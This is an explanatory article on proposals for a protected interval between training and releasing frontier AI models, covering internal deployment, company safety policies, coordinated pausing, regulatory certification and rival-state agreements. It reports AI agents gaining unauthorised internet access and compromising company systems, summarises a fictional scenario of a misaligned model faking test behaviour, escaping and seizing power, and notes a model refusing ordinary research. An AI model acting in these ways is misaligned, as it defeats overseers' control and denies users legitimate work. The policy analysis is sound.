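# Separating the building of AI models from their release: proposals for time to reflect

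## The stages between training a model and releasing it

The companies that build the most capable AI models generally release them within weeks or months of finishing them. Some researchers and policymakers propose a protected interval between finishing a model and releasing it, in which the developer and others would decide whether to release it at all, to whom, and on what terms. The idea has no single founding text. It appears in plans for government licensing, in companies' own safety policies and in arguments over particular models, and its supporters differ on how the time should be used.

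In the weeks between training and release, employees may already be using the model, outside testers may be probing it, and a few chosen customers may have it long before the public does.

### From the training run to the public

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. One of them, Anthropic, has published a detailed account of how its model Claude Mythos Preview went from training to a restricted release in the first half of 2026.

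Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. Anthropic used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant and includes most of the safety training, such as training to refuse harmful requests. During training, the company saves snapshots of the model. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards.

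During training, only the developer's own staff can use the model, and the developer alone decides what happens to it. The developer can also reverse almost anything by stopping the run, going back to an earlier snapshot or deleting the result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

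Some harms are possible even this early. Thieves could copy the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, and the developer could not take back a stolen copy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that merely storing a powerful model may be an unacceptable security risk. A model can also get past its developer's restrictions during training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

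Evaluation is nominally the next stage, but in practice it runs alongside all the others. Its main component is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can give serious help with harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes policies under which companies test models during training, before deployment and afterwards. Anthropic also brought in outside groups, including government organisations, to evaluate Mythos. The developer can end a tester's access at any time and decides what to do about the results.

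Early test results can change the plan before a model is finished. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests of a model named Astra that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's policy applies that label to, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

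Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for the company's own AI research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is now doing useful work. They note that employees often have a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer would get. It may write to the company's code or launch training runs. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, describes access arrangements ranging from the whole company to a few teams or executives.

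Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos to review it internally for 24 hours before staff could use it widely, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Staff access began on 24 February 2026. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues calculate that this was at least six weeks before the public heard of the model, and they say such private use normally lasts weeks or months.

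A company can withdraw a model from its own staff. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI did so with a model built for long, open-ended tasks, after a monitored rollout revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The company partly restored access after adding new tests. The work a model has already done is harder to withdraw, because code stays in use and research results feed into the next model. Kwon and Casper therefore place internal deployment upstream of public release.

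In a limited release, the developer gives chosen outside partners access to the model, but not the public. Anthropic offered Mythos to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity only, and withheld general access for months. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can end a partner's access, though the partner keeps whatever it has learned.

Public release means anyone can access the model through a product, a paid interface or published weights. Partnership on AI, which drafts shared practices for the industry, distinguishes hosted access from release of the weights in its *Deployment Guidance*. A developer that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, tighten the limits or switch it off. Some effects last even then, since rivals may already have trained their own models on its answers. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone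 can download and run.

A company's senior staff normally decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk has the power to approve a model. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk. These are all release gates, conditions that a model has to meet before release, and the people who apply them work for the company that wants to launch the model or sit on its board. Governments have also begun to get involved, in the United States through an executive order of June 2026.

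The stages can overlap, although *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for government approval of frontier models, relied on a standard development pipeline with a check at each step. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos in February, but the company ran most of its published tests on the final snapshot. The model was therefore already in use at the start of the pre-release interval, the time between the end of training and public release. The end of training may become harder to identify. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep retraining an internal system without producing a distinct new version. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, expects the same difficulty with agents that keep learning while in use.

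### Why finishing leads on to releasing

The most obvious reason to release a model soon after training it is money. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over a hundred million dollars each and projected a billion by 2027. A company that has spent this much on a model earns nothing from outside customers until it gives them access.

Delaying a release also ties up computers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity in September 2026 that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier. When chips are that scarce, those a company sets aside for a postponed launch could have been used to train or serve other models. Precautions also take computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power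 as running the monitored models.

Investors who paid for the training run want sales, and engineers who spent a year on a model mostly want people to use it. But staff can also push for caution. Siddiqui connects OpenAI's more cautious tone that September with resignations and with public warnings from former researchers.

Competition adds time pressure to these stages. Suppose companies A and B finish comparable models in the same month, and both think three months of checks would be right. Each fears that if it waits and the other does not, the other will win the customers and have more money for its next model. Both therefore launch after one month, having done a third of the checking they thought proper, and neither has gained on the other. In a race dynamic like this, each developer moves faster than it thinks wise because it fears that another will overtake it. The pressure depends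 on a developer's lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next. If A were six months ahead, it could take its three months and still launch first.

Developers describe their own position similarly. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and wrote that their September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company has reason to overstate its sacrifices. Still, Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with staff in September, and according to Siddiqui's report, agreement among competitors might be hard to reach.

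The same pressures apply to internal deployment and meet less resistance there. A company can use a model in its own research without preparing a product, and Kwon and Casper judge this advantage too valuable for companies to forgo. A developer may therefore take its time releasing a model to customers but rush to give it to its own staff.

### What the time would be for

An interval between training a model and releasing it can be used to test the model, prepare outsiders for it, or consider whether releasing it is wise. Supporters often fail to distinguish these purposes, although they require different amounts of time and different people.

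Of the stages between training and release, testing has the clearest end. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes two standards from 2025 that give at least 20 business days as a suitable period for many evaluations. One of them is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The longest outside access that miclchen could document among models of that time was METR's access to OpenAI's GPT-5, which began four weeks before the model's release in August 2025. METR spent about three of those weeks on active evaluation.

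The time it takes to prepare outsiders for a release depends on how much work they have to do. Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It found "thousands" of serious ones in a month of tests, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. When *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* appeared, 99% of the serious flaws had not been fixed, and Anthropic had not said how many it had confirmed. A limited release gives defenders a chance to repair such flaws before attackers have the same tool. Twenty business days might be plenty of time to test a model of this kind, but far too little to repair the software it can exploit.

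The Mythos case also shows that a model can pass its risk assessment and still not be ready for public release. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and said its safety policy did not require it to withhold general access. It withheld access anyway so that the model would first be used defensively.

Deliberation is harder to schedule, because no test result settles it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing practice in which companies must justify a release by showing that the system is safe enough. This does not settle whether people want such a model in the world, or who should decide on their behalf. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman raise a similar question about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They would rather never build it than lose control of it, and they want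 society to decide how far it should exceed human intelligence. They are concerned with building AI as well as releasing it. But as Constantin noted, they do not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it. A plan for deliberation before release would also have to specify both.

### Which stage "deployment" means

Much of the argument about intervals depends on what "deployment" means, and people use the word for different stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* uses it for the act of releasing a system. Kwon and Casper also apply it to employees' use. Meta counts five kinds: internal deployment, limited deployment, controlled deployment (to a set percentage of a product's users), closed release and open release.

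Laws and bills are also inconsistent or unclear about internal use. Kwon and Casper read a proposed federal act in the United States as applying only once a developer releases a system externally, and California's SB 53 as covering internal use without defining how extensive that use must be. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use as an open question. A rule of "no deployment without review" could therefore stop a company's own researchers from using a model, or let them use it for a year while the public waits. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, opposes delaying only public deployment but accepts such a delay if development and internal deployment slow down too.

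That essay represents one of the two main positions against an interval. On this view, the danger starts with internal use, so a delay before public release comes too late and widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best the public can use. The other position is that developers and society learn what a model does mainly by releasing it early and watching, an approach that OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls "iterative deployment". Critics and supporters of an interval disagree about whether it would weaken the race between developers, whether the extra time would improve the release decision, and whether anyone could enforce it.

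## Proposals for a required interval before release

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, makes the broadest argument for protecting time to think. He wants to decouple deliberation from competition. He is writing about how humanity should work out its values over the coming decades, but his account of how competition spoils reflection also applies to a company deciding whether to release a model. It helps in judging the more practical designs, which differ in what starts the interval, what ends it and who decides.

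### Deliberation and competition

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements by talking to each other. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, campaigning for office and fighting wars. It pushes people to change in whatever ways help them win. They hand decisions to the first AI available, whether or not they trust its judgement, and adopt whichever ideas spread most easily. Christiano expects AI to speed all this up, and he fears that people will end up in a future they would never have chosen.

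Christiano imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. He thinks such a pause would be very hard to arrange, because it would have to cover both fighting and any economic activity that might give one of them an advantage later. He would rather let the competition continue and protect their deliberation from it. Alice and Bob would each have an AI system that earns money, defends its owner and builds up influence. They could think for as long as they liked, then tell the systems how to use what they had gained. The arrangement depends on alignment, because if the AIs that compete best have goals of their own, those goals will shape the future and Alice's and Bob's conclusions will hardly matter.

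Persuasion is a weak point in the plan. Alice and Bob need to talk in order to deliberate, but Alice can also use the conversation to compete, by filtering what she tells Bob, misleading him or playing on his fears. Each then has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, which restarts the race. Christiano credits much of this worry to Wei Dai, who has pressed it for years, and admits he has no clean answer. Deliberating separately would make Alice and Bob safer from each other, but they would no longer learn from their exchanges.

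Dai also doubts that people reason well without competition. Good habits of thought may have spread largely because societies that had them outcompeted others, and the habits may decay without that pressure. Christiano accepts that competition keeps people honest to some degree, but he is more hopeful. He guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by about a fifth and Dai put the loss above half, though neither had much evidence for a number.

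A required interval before release is closer to the pause that Christiano found hard to arrange than to his own solution. It stops a company from competing to sell its model but lets it keep training the next one. It is also far shorter than the ten or more years of deliberation Christiano had in mind, and he doubted that even ten years was realistic.

Christiano's diagnosis applies to AI releases better than his remedy does. A company whose rival is about to launch has to consider how to keep its customers, and may never properly consider whether the release is wise. The worry about persuasion also applies, because the company that wants to launch holds most of the evidence about the model and can choose what to show. Christiano also points out that Alice and Bob would find it easiest to promise each other fair treatment before either knows who will win. That is a reason to set the rules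 for AI releases before anyone knows which company will have the most capable model.

### Conditions that developers set for themselves

Several frontier developers already have policies that require them to delay releasing a dangerous model. The delay starts when tests show that the model has reached a capability threshold, and it ends when the company judges its safeguards good enough. It has no set length and could be zero if the safeguards were ready in advance.

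The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. The company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Astra's suspected Critical cyber capability therefore affected training as well as release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment while the largest run stayed on hold. OpenAI did not name anyone outside the company to decide when the evidence was sufficient.

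According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group bases its advice to the leadership on two reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union, but this document leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

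In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company revised the policy several times before releasing a substantially rewritten version in February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains that the company no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do because, if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

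Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. First, if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it believes it has lost its significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

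Neither promise covers a close race against a rival whose precautions are poor or unknown, when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not oblige it to pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

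The policy also covers some models that the public cannot use. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff may already be using the model by then, so the rule gives outsiders information about internal deployment but does not require an interval before it.

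In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI scored highest on whether a company commits to halt development when its safeguards fall short, at 50% each, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. Anthropic's score reflects the promise it has since withdrawn. Meta's commitment applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it could no longer apply if another developer had an equally dangerous model. xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down.

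Companies do much better at describing how they decide. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Readers can often learn from these policies who will take part in the decision, but not what finding would make the company wait. Even the procedures leave room for discretion. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can decide without its advisory group. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments rather than conduct, and a company with a vague policy may still behave cautiously.

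Some of the conditions for release have also become easier to meet. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, unlike the second, lets the company justify a deployment partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. Under a clause like this, each release by a rival makes the next one easier to defend, so the company's decision depends partly on what its competitors do.

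### Pausing together after one company's test

A company's own policy does not restrain its rivals. In 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that if one company discovers a danger in its work, all companies should stop similar work.

The scheme has five steps. Suppose company A tests a new model and finds that it can help design a biological weapon. A stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research. A, or an outside body, then notifies companies B and C, which pause work on their own similar models. During the pause, A isolates the dangerous model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed the test and tries to make it safer. The companies resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the test that started the pause.

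During the pause, developers would also have to restrict access to similar models they had already released. They cannot do this with an open-weight model, so Alaga and Schuett say that participants should not publish the weights of frontier models at all.

They describe four versions:

- In the voluntary version, companies publish their test results and each decides for itself when to pause and resume. Only public pressure and whistleblowers hold them to it.
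- Under a pausing agreement, companies sign a contract, monitor each other and decide together when to resume. A company that breaks the contract pays a penalty.
- With a mutual auditor, one outside organisation tests everyone's models, notifies the other companies of a failure and gives permission to resume.
- Under a legal requirement, a regulator supervises the pause, can impose fines, and decides when it ends on the auditor's recommendation.

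Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both desirable and feasible. They liked the voluntary version least, since a company that runs its own tests can arrange to pass them. Under the contract, a company could pay the penalty and carry on. The contract might also be illegal, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and they wanted specialist lawyers to examine the question. Separate contracts with a third party might avoid this legal problem.

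The scheme's clear advantage over making every model wait is that it doesn't delay harmless models. The paper also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree on what counts as "sufficiently dangerous", and Alaga and Schuett leave that threshold to later research. They also do not settle how similar two models must be before a failure by one stops the other. A broad definition of similarity could let one bad result halt the whole industry, while a narrow one could let company B change its training data and carry on.

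Anthropic's Mythos model, which can break into widely used software, shows why these definitions matter. Anthropic restricted its own model. Under coordinated pausing, its rivals might also have had to hold back models with similar abilities while defenders repaired the software. The pause would still have ended when the models met a safety standard, with no requirement to consider whether people wanted them released at all.

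### Permission from a regulator

Drug regulation offers a precedent for making companies wait for outside approval. In 1937 an American firm sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse it. In 1962, after another disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. *Certified Safe* presents the extra time as only part of the reform, alongside the requirement for better evidence.

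The plan in *Certified Safe* is modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A company applies for permission before it trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It tells the regulator what the model is, how long training will take, what abilities to expect at each stage and how it will prevent theft. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release and the company plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets out how the company may release it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

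The regulator thus writes the requirements before anyone has a finished product to defend. Coordinated pausing lets a model go ahead unless it fails a test, while certification holds it back until the company has shown that it is safe. Certification therefore holds back a model whose test results are unclear. Neither rule protects against a danger that nobody has thought of and the available tests miss.

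American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. But that industry knows a good deal about why aircraft crash, and AI regulators would have to start without comparable knowledge. *Certified Safe* names among its main unsolved problems how to write a complete list of requirements and how to design experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Until somebody solves these, an approval could give false comfort, and a refusal could hold back a harmless model for months. The plan treats unsanctioned internal deployment as a breach of the rules and lists it first among the obstacles. A regulator can easily see a product launch but may not notice researchers using an uncertified model in their own offices.

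In June 2026 the idea gained support from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies it would bind. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for rules modelled on aviation safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic had earlier favoured transparency laws because nobody could yet tell what form the risks would take, and premature rules might have missed the worst of them. He thinks Mythos ended this uncertainty, at least for cyberattacks, and that biological risks may soon follow.

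Amodei wants a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could belong to a government agency or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or deter a model's deployment if the assessment led it to conclude that the model posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to reverse a release.

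He would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The limits matter because a government that can block models could threaten a company it dislikes. But the limits also narrow what anyone can consider during the interval. Officials could stop a model because it helps people make biological weapons, but not because the public had not yet decided whether it wanted AI to do most office work.

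Amodei sets no minimum or maximum length for the tests. In the same essay he complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through regulators, and asks for faster approval of medicines that AI helps to discover. A regulator of AI could become just as slow, especially if it had to invent its tests as it went along. He also does not make clear whether the government could stop a company from using a model internally. Two of the four risks, loss of control and automated research, can arise from internal use before any release.

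### Deciding in advance what must be finished

A regulator takes years to set up, so Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, look for a first step that one company could take alone. They wrote in October, after Amodei and other industry leaders said that AI was advancing too fast and that no company could slow it alone.

One proposal would have each developer publish two numbers for every new generation of model. The first, the time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, the time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it defined in advance. The team has to establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

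Suppose a company builds a model in eight months and its team takes three months to check it. With AI doing more of the work, the company then builds the next model in two months, but checking still takes three. The second model is ready before the team has finished checking the first. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for this backlog, in which a company trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one.

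They set no safe ratio between the two numbers, because a review's length does not determine its quality. Instead, the company publishes in advance a list of what it must finish before its next important step. The list might include particular tests, a review of recent incidents, and a decision either to resolve or to openly accept each serious uncertainty. The interval lasts until the company has completed the list. If a launch date is approaching and a test is still missing, the company can decide the test is unnecessary only if it does so publicly.

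A case from OpenAI shows why the time to check matters. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents that the company was training and evaluating. They understood its significance only after an audit in July. By then, agents had compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that a company with full access to its own systems can see a warning long before it understands it, although, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, one delay of two months does not show how long a review ought to take.

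At first the developer would keep both clocks itself, and could cheat by starting the building clock late or writing an easy list. The next stage would be a contract with an independent supervisor, who would keep the clocks and have the authority to stop certain actions, which could include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above some level of capability, or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company paid its own supervisor. The final stage would be legislation.

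Rosenbacke and colleagues also explain how to deliberate in more detail than the other proposals do. Under their design, a named person must be responsible for each important decision, and someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the outcome must be able to challenge it beforehand. The record would show whether the decision-maker accepted, overruled or ignored the challenge. They would judge the arrangement partly by how many decisions changed as a result. This is a useful test of any interval, because a company can wait three months without reconsidering anything.

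The first stage alone does not require an interval before release. A company could report that its review debt is growing and still launch, and the researchers ask nobody to slow down for now. Their proposals draw on practices in banking, medicine and other fields, but they accept that the theory behind the proposals does not prove they would work for AI.

### An agreement before either rival deploys

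Governments may face a version of the problem that no company policy or national regulator can solve. Suppose a state has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears what the rival will do. It could accept this, as the United States accepted that the Soviet Union would get nuclear weapons instead of attacking to prevent it. It could threaten sanctions, sabotage or force, or the two states could reach an agreement before either deploys.

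The main argument for an agreement is that the alternatives look worse. Acceptance leaves one state to decide alone how much safety is enough and whose values the AI will serve, while threats can escalate into war. Under an agreement, each side would promise not to deploy its system until it could prove the system was aligned, and to keep to agreed uses. The negotiations would amount to a "short reflection" before deployment, leaving larger questions for the "long reflection" that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested humanity should undertake later.

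This design comes closest to Christiano's concerns, because the parties would discuss what they want AI to do as well as whether it is safe. It is also the hardest to finish. States might readily agree to let AI search for medicines or design better solar panels. They would find it harder to agree on research in fundamental physics, since it could lead to new weapons. Even a system for deflecting asteroids could have military uses. While the talks continued, the side with better AI would gain power and have less and less reason to compromise, which is the danger Christiano sees in negotiating slowly during a fast competition.

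"Deployment" has an unusually broad meaning here that includes acting on an AI's recommendations while the system stays in a closed environment, and even starting a training run that will probably produce advanced AI. So a government would not comply if it kept the model secret but used it to plan its foreign policy.

Each state would need to verify that the other was complying. The options include advance notice of large training runs, inspections, and a lock on certain computations that could be opened only with both states' consent. Nobody has shown that such measures would provide enough assurance. The argument also assumes that states control the technology, that they know how advanced their rivals are, and that advanced AI arrives suddenly as a single system. If progress is gradual and spread across many companies, the states will struggle to identify the moment before deployment.

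OpenAI says it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards and support compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. It has not said what event would start a joint delay or who could end one.

### Fixed waits, conditions and agreements

The simplest design would require developers to wait a set time before releasing any covered model, such as the 20 business days that some testing standards suggest or a 30-day window for government access. A company can plan around a fixed date, and outsiders can easily tell whether it has waited, but the date stays the same whatever anyone finds. Release could instead depend on the developer meeting a condition. The wait would then vary with the evidence, although somebody would have to judge when the condition had been met. An agreement can cover rivals that no single company or government controls,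 provided that they all sign and keep to it. These designs can also be combined, as in the American drug law of 1962, which set a deadline for the regulator and a standard of evidence for the company.

| Design | Type | What starts the interval | What ends it | Who decides | Does it cover internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set number of days | Fixed wait | The end of training, or notice to an outside body | The date | Nobody, unless someone can extend the wait | Only if the rule counts staff use as deployment |
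| Developer's own policy | Condition | A test finds that a model has reached a capability threshold | The company judges its safeguards sufficient | Company leaders, sometimes with the board | In part, through safeguards during development or published risk analyses |
| Coordinated pausing | Condition, with an agreement in some versions | One company's model fails a test | The developers reach a safety threshold | The developers, a shared auditor or a regulator | Largely, because the developer must isolate the dangerous model |
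| Certification | Condition | Training ends, under a permit granted before it began | The model meets every requirement | A regulator | Yes, though secret use would be hard to detect |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | Condition | A model exceeds a threshold of computing power | Testers report and the government does not block the model | The government | Unclear |
| Completion rule | Condition | The developer approaches its next important step | It has finished everything on a list published in advance | The developer at first, later an independent supervisor | Yes, if the list applies to internal steps |
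| Agreement between rival states | Agreement | A rival comes close to being able to deploy | The parties agree on proof of safety and on permitted uses | The states together | Yes, including acting on the advice of an unreleased model |

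## The objection that the danger starts with internal use

Delaying a model's public release cannot prevent harm that happens while the developer's own staff are using it. Several research groups made this point in 2025. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published on the blog AI Futures Notes in late June 2026, argues that the delay could itself be dangerous if development and internal use continue. At the time, Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from the public, and the American government had used export controls to delay another Anthropic model, Claude Fable.

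### How an unreleased model could shape its successor

The author is mainly concerned with two catastrophes. In one, an AI system seizes power to pursue goals that no human has. In the other, an AI system seizes power on behalf of one person or a small group.

Either could come about through a cycle. A company finishes a model and uses it for AI research, where it helps build a more capable one. The company then releases this second model. If the second model is both able and inclined to seize power, it does. If not, the company uses it for AI research, and the cycle repeats.

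The author thinks a check at public release would come too late, even though the catastrophe in this account follows one. Once AI does the research, a model's goals determine the goals of the model it builds, so bad goals could pass to a successor before anyone outside the company has seen either model. The author illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Its descendant kills humanity in 2030, long after the last chance to intervene.

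A company could still refuse to release the successor until it was safe. The author accepts that this might work in theory, since a system would need more ability to take over from inside a company than after a release, but expects it to fail in practice. A model that capable might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people arguing over its release. It would also be so useful that competition would push the company to release it, and it might escape or be stolen.

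The argument applies best to models that can do AI research largely without people. While staff still choose the experiments and read the code, they have some chance of noticing that a model is steering the work, and one model's goals have less influence on the next model's. *AI 2027* illustrates the scenario the author has in mind but is not evidence that it will happen. One reader of the essay thought the author had underrated the problem, because a model in internal use seemed much more likely to seize power than a released one. If so, the catastrophe might happen before any model was up for release and could be checked.

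### What a wider gap would do

Whether a delay widens the gap between the models a company's staff use and the ones the public can use depends on what the company does while it waits. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and gives each one to its staff at once. If it releases each model a month later, the public has the same model as the staff for two months out of every three. If it waits six months, the public is always two models behind if the company keeps building, but never more than one behind if it stops building during the wait. The author therefore objects only to delays during which development and internal use continue.

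The author wants to keep the gap small mainly because people cannot prepare for abilities they do not know exist, and because a company that alone has the best AI gains power over everyone else. Wider access would also let outsiders use strong models to do safety research or to reason and coordinate better. The author thinks a limited release to chosen partners would secure some of these benefits but miss most of them.

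*Model access for third-parties*, a post from the same summer, shows why a lag that does little harm now could matter more later. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model at time T speeds up software research. If outsiders get each model after a delay of δ, the insiders' advantage is U(T) / U(T − δ). If U doubles every three months, a three-month lag gives insiders a constant twofold advantage. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the same lag gives them a growing advantage.

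The post applies this to projections from the AI Futures Project, which forecast a very steep acceleration. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders three months behind would work about twice as fast. By May 2029, these multiples would be 1,700 and 84, so the insiders' advantage would grow from a factor of 1.4 to about 20. The post argues that the projections overstate the gap because outsiders would do other kinds of work, in which AI helps less. It also offers a guess that public models will trail internal ones by three to six months.

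Commercial pressure can push a company either to release a model or to keep it internal. *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a company has strong reasons to guard a system that speeds up its research, and predicts that some important systems may never reach the public. A reader of *Model access for third-parties* doubted this, asking how companies could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. The post's author replied that revenue might keep growing as more customers adopted models at Mythos's level, and that companies could raise money by giving investors private demonstrations or turning to the government.

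A short interval before release would not guarantee a small gap either. *Model access for third-parties* lists four other causes: companies may never release their best models, add safeguards that limit what outsiders can do, charge too much, or withhold the tools for adapting a model.

### Where the case for delay survives

*Beware delaying public deployment* is a tentative essay. Its author published it with little editing and says they are far from confident and could easily change their mind. The essay also concedes several points to the other side.

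One author thinks that delaying the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the danger in the short term. The author finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years, because early release also lets more defenders prepare, and thinks delay is probably harmful after that. The balance could differ between threats. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model that refuses to help with them hinders defenders less.

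The author describes a strategy that might work best against misuse: deliberately keeping a wide gap between internal and public models so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. This would be expensive and take discipline. If public models then improved suddenly, perhaps because another developer released a strong one, society would be less prepared than if they had improved gradually.

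Release also helps rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers (distillation). This speeds up AI development and shrinks the leading developer's advantage. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing early, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. A developer could block requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, but such filters can also block other work. Researchers discussing *Model access for third-parties* reported that Claude Fable had refused ordinary strategy research, though they could not tell which safeguard was responsible.

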